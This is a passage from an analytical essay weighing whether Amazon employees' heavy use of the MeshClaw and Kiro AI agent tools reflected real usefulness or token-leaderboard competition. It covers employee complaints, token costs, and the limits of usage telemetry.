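Another Amazon team described similar work in more detail in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. The team runs the service that connects Kiro's products to language models. Its agent investigated production problems and wrote a brief. The on-call engineer read the brief, made a decision, and typed one sentence, such as "address the production bug". This could save an engineer a lot of searching at night. But the agent ran on Kiro CLI rather than on MeshClaw or Kiro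 Crew. The team also works on Kiro, so it probably had more skill with the software, and more reason to make it succeed, than most teams at Amazon.

Nearly 500 people contributed to MeshClaw, which is better evidence that it was useful. Adding a feature takes much more effort than installing a program, and someone who only wanted a higher token count had little reason to make the code handle an unusual case. Contributors may also have had their careers in mind. An engineer whom Bansal calls Lisa said that Amazon's promotion documents now include a question about how the candidate has used AI, and work on a popular AI tool would be a good answer. Amazon told Bansal that it doesn't instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Most contributors probably found MeshClaw useful, since Kiro describes them as filling gaps in their own work, but they were a small minority of adopters.

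### Complaints about Amazon's AI tools

Bansal spoke to more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, who said that Amazon's push to use AI was hurting their productivity. Her article came out in March, two months before the Financial Times report, and doesn't mention MeshClaw, but some of the complaints were about Kiro, on which MeshClaw ran. A developer whom Bansal calls Dina said that Kiro often produced flawed code that she had to fix or throw away.

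Lisa said that AI tools helped in about one of every three attempts. That rate can still be worthwhile if failures waste little time. If a success saves an hour and each failure wastes 20 minutes, three attempts save 20 minutes overall, but they lose 20 minutes if each failure wastes 40. In Lisa's experience, even the successful attempts often needed checking and correction with colleagues, which took longer than doing the work without AI.

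Employees' estimates of the time they save can also be wrong. A software engineer whom Bansal calls Denny described a teammate who said an internal agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. Denny looked at the code review and found dozens of comments from colleagues about basic problems. The teammate may have saved a week of writing while giving the reviewers extra work. A MeshClaw user could have made the same mistake, especially if someone else had to check the agent's output.

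Amazon's spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, replied that the "vast majority" of teams reported getting a lot of value from the AI tools they used. Amazon hears from far more employees than a reporter can interview, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a newspaper. But employees worried about layoffs may also give their employer a more favourable answer than they would give a friend.

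404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* describes a Slack channel where employees share memes about Amazon's faulty AI coding product and call its output "slop". The jokes are good evidence of frustration but weak evidence that the tools were useless, because people often mock software they rely on. In one Hacker News comment, a self-described Amazon employee said that the channel was great and that they liked Kiro CLI.

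### Whether people chose it freely

Muhammad Ishaq, the outside executive, took MeshClaw's growth "without a mandate" as a sign that it solved real problems. As far as the published accounts show, he was right that Amazon did not mandate its use. The company's 80 per cent target covered AI in general.

The target also doesn't explain MeshClaw's growth well, because there were easier ways to meet it than setting up an agent. Most developers may already have been meeting it. Garman said in 2025 that around 80 per cent of the firm's developers used AI "in some way" every day, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*.

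Still, Ishaq's conclusion doesn't follow. The token leaderboards gave employees a reason to choose MeshClaw over a chatbot even if both did the job equally well, because agents use more tokens. Managers could also encourage people to try a tool without requiring it. Denny's manager kept suggesting tools from internal hackathons, which Denny found "half-baked". Another engineer, whom Bansal calls Sarah, said that her team's principal engineer checked a dashboard of the team's AI use every day and had been pushing the team to use it more.

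The Hacker News commenter, by contrast, hadn't seen a push to use AI at all costs. They mentioned MeshClaw as one of many tools that employees were building, and said nobody tracked the adoption of these tools for redundancy purposes, by which they probably meant layoffs.

The commenter's account and those of the newspapers' anonymous sources deserve about the same weight. They are useful evidence of what each person saw, but not of how common it was in such a large company. The reporters probably knew who their sources were, while nobody appears to have confirmed that the commenter works at Amazon. But readers can't check the anonymous sources either, and a confirmed employee's team isn't necessarily typical. The accounts may all be right, since a software engineer whom Bansal calls Jack said of the AI-use dashboard that "every team treats it differently".

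Daily usage figures from the weeks around KiroRank's closure on 29 May could help separate useful work from competition, but Amazon hasn't published them. If MeshClaw use fell sharply in June, many people had probably been running it for their rank. Usefulness would be a better explanation if use barely changed, although some employees may have kept their totals up because managers could still see them.

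### Why high token use doesn't prove waste

Outside developers complained that Kiro Crew can use tokens much faster than Kiro CLI, though InfoQ gives no measurements to support this. The complaint is plausible because Kiro Crew has stored memory, subagents and scheduled jobs. Mathi M, a senior solution architect at Verizon, instead expected a saving because users wouldn't have to explain the same background in every session. Both could be right if the software uses more tokens but saves people time.

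Outside users pay for those tokens. In April, Kiro charged $20 a month for 1,000 credits, its unit of paid use, and four cents for each extra credit. Suppose a scheduled job uses two credits per run. Running once each weekday to write a brief, it would use about 44 credits a month, well within the plan. If it ran every 15 minutes, it would use 5,760 credits a month and bring the bill to about $210. Someone who saw that bill would have good reason to check whether the job was worth running.

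Amazon employees may not have had that reason. The Hacker News commenter wrote that staff could use the models on Amazon Bedrock for free and without limits, though another commenter had heard from an Amazon worker that there were token budgets. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* makes a similar point about employees of companies that develop models, who don't feel the cost of running many agents. Free tokens make waste easier, but they also let people run useful experiments they might not have paid for themselves.

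A large total can also come from ordinary work. In *Claude Token Consumption spiked*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user asked why their token use had jumped to between 90 and 130 million. The reply pointed to two sessions with 119 and 188 rounds of tool calls. Most of the total was cached text, which costs less than new text. The hypothetical forgotten MeshClaw job, which checks pull requests every 15 minutes, would use about 129 million tokens in a week, so someone who saw only the totals couldn't distinguish it from the programmer's work.

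Some managers think very high use can pay for itself. Roytburg reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. This is one executive's estimate for one engineer, who was presumably already very productive, but it shows why a company might not want to treat its heaviest users as its most wasteful.

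Finding waste requires records of individual runs. GitHub built a daily check that looks for unusual activity in its own automated workflows, such as a job that normally takes four model calls but suddenly takes 18. With the context sizes in the pull-request example, the longer run would use about six times as many tokens. A second program examines the workflow and its logs and suggests improvements. These checks can't establish whether the work was useful, because the job may have taken 18 calls on a harder problem, and an efficient four-call job may produce a report that nobody reads.

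To tell how useful the runs were, Amazon would need to connect each one to what happened afterwards, such as whether an engineer read the brief or merged the agent's code, and how much time colleagues spent correcting it. Kiro Crew's records of scheduled runs cover the cost but not the benefit.

### What the public telemetry counts

The telemetry that installed copies of Kiro Crew send back to Kiro can't show how much of the use was useful either. The daily signal in the August release contained only a random installation number, the versions of Kiro Crew and Python, the installation method, and whether this was the first run. Kiro uses the signals to count "Daily Active Crews". The program also sends a separate anonymous receipt when someone installs or updates an official App.

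A Crew in this count is a running copy of the software, so someone who runs Kiro Crew on a laptop, a desktop and a server counts as three. The count also misses some copies, because users and administrators can turn the signal off and the software doesn't send it from automated test systems.

The daily signal contains no token totals, prompts or results, so a copy that helps an engineer fix an outage counts the same as one that runs 96 pointless checks or sits idle all day. Kiro chose to collect so little partly to protect privacy. It cut the list from nine details to five because the others, such as processor type, could have made a particular copy easier to identify.

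The product measurements Kiro added in November may cover more, but they started too late to include any MeshClaw use in the spring.
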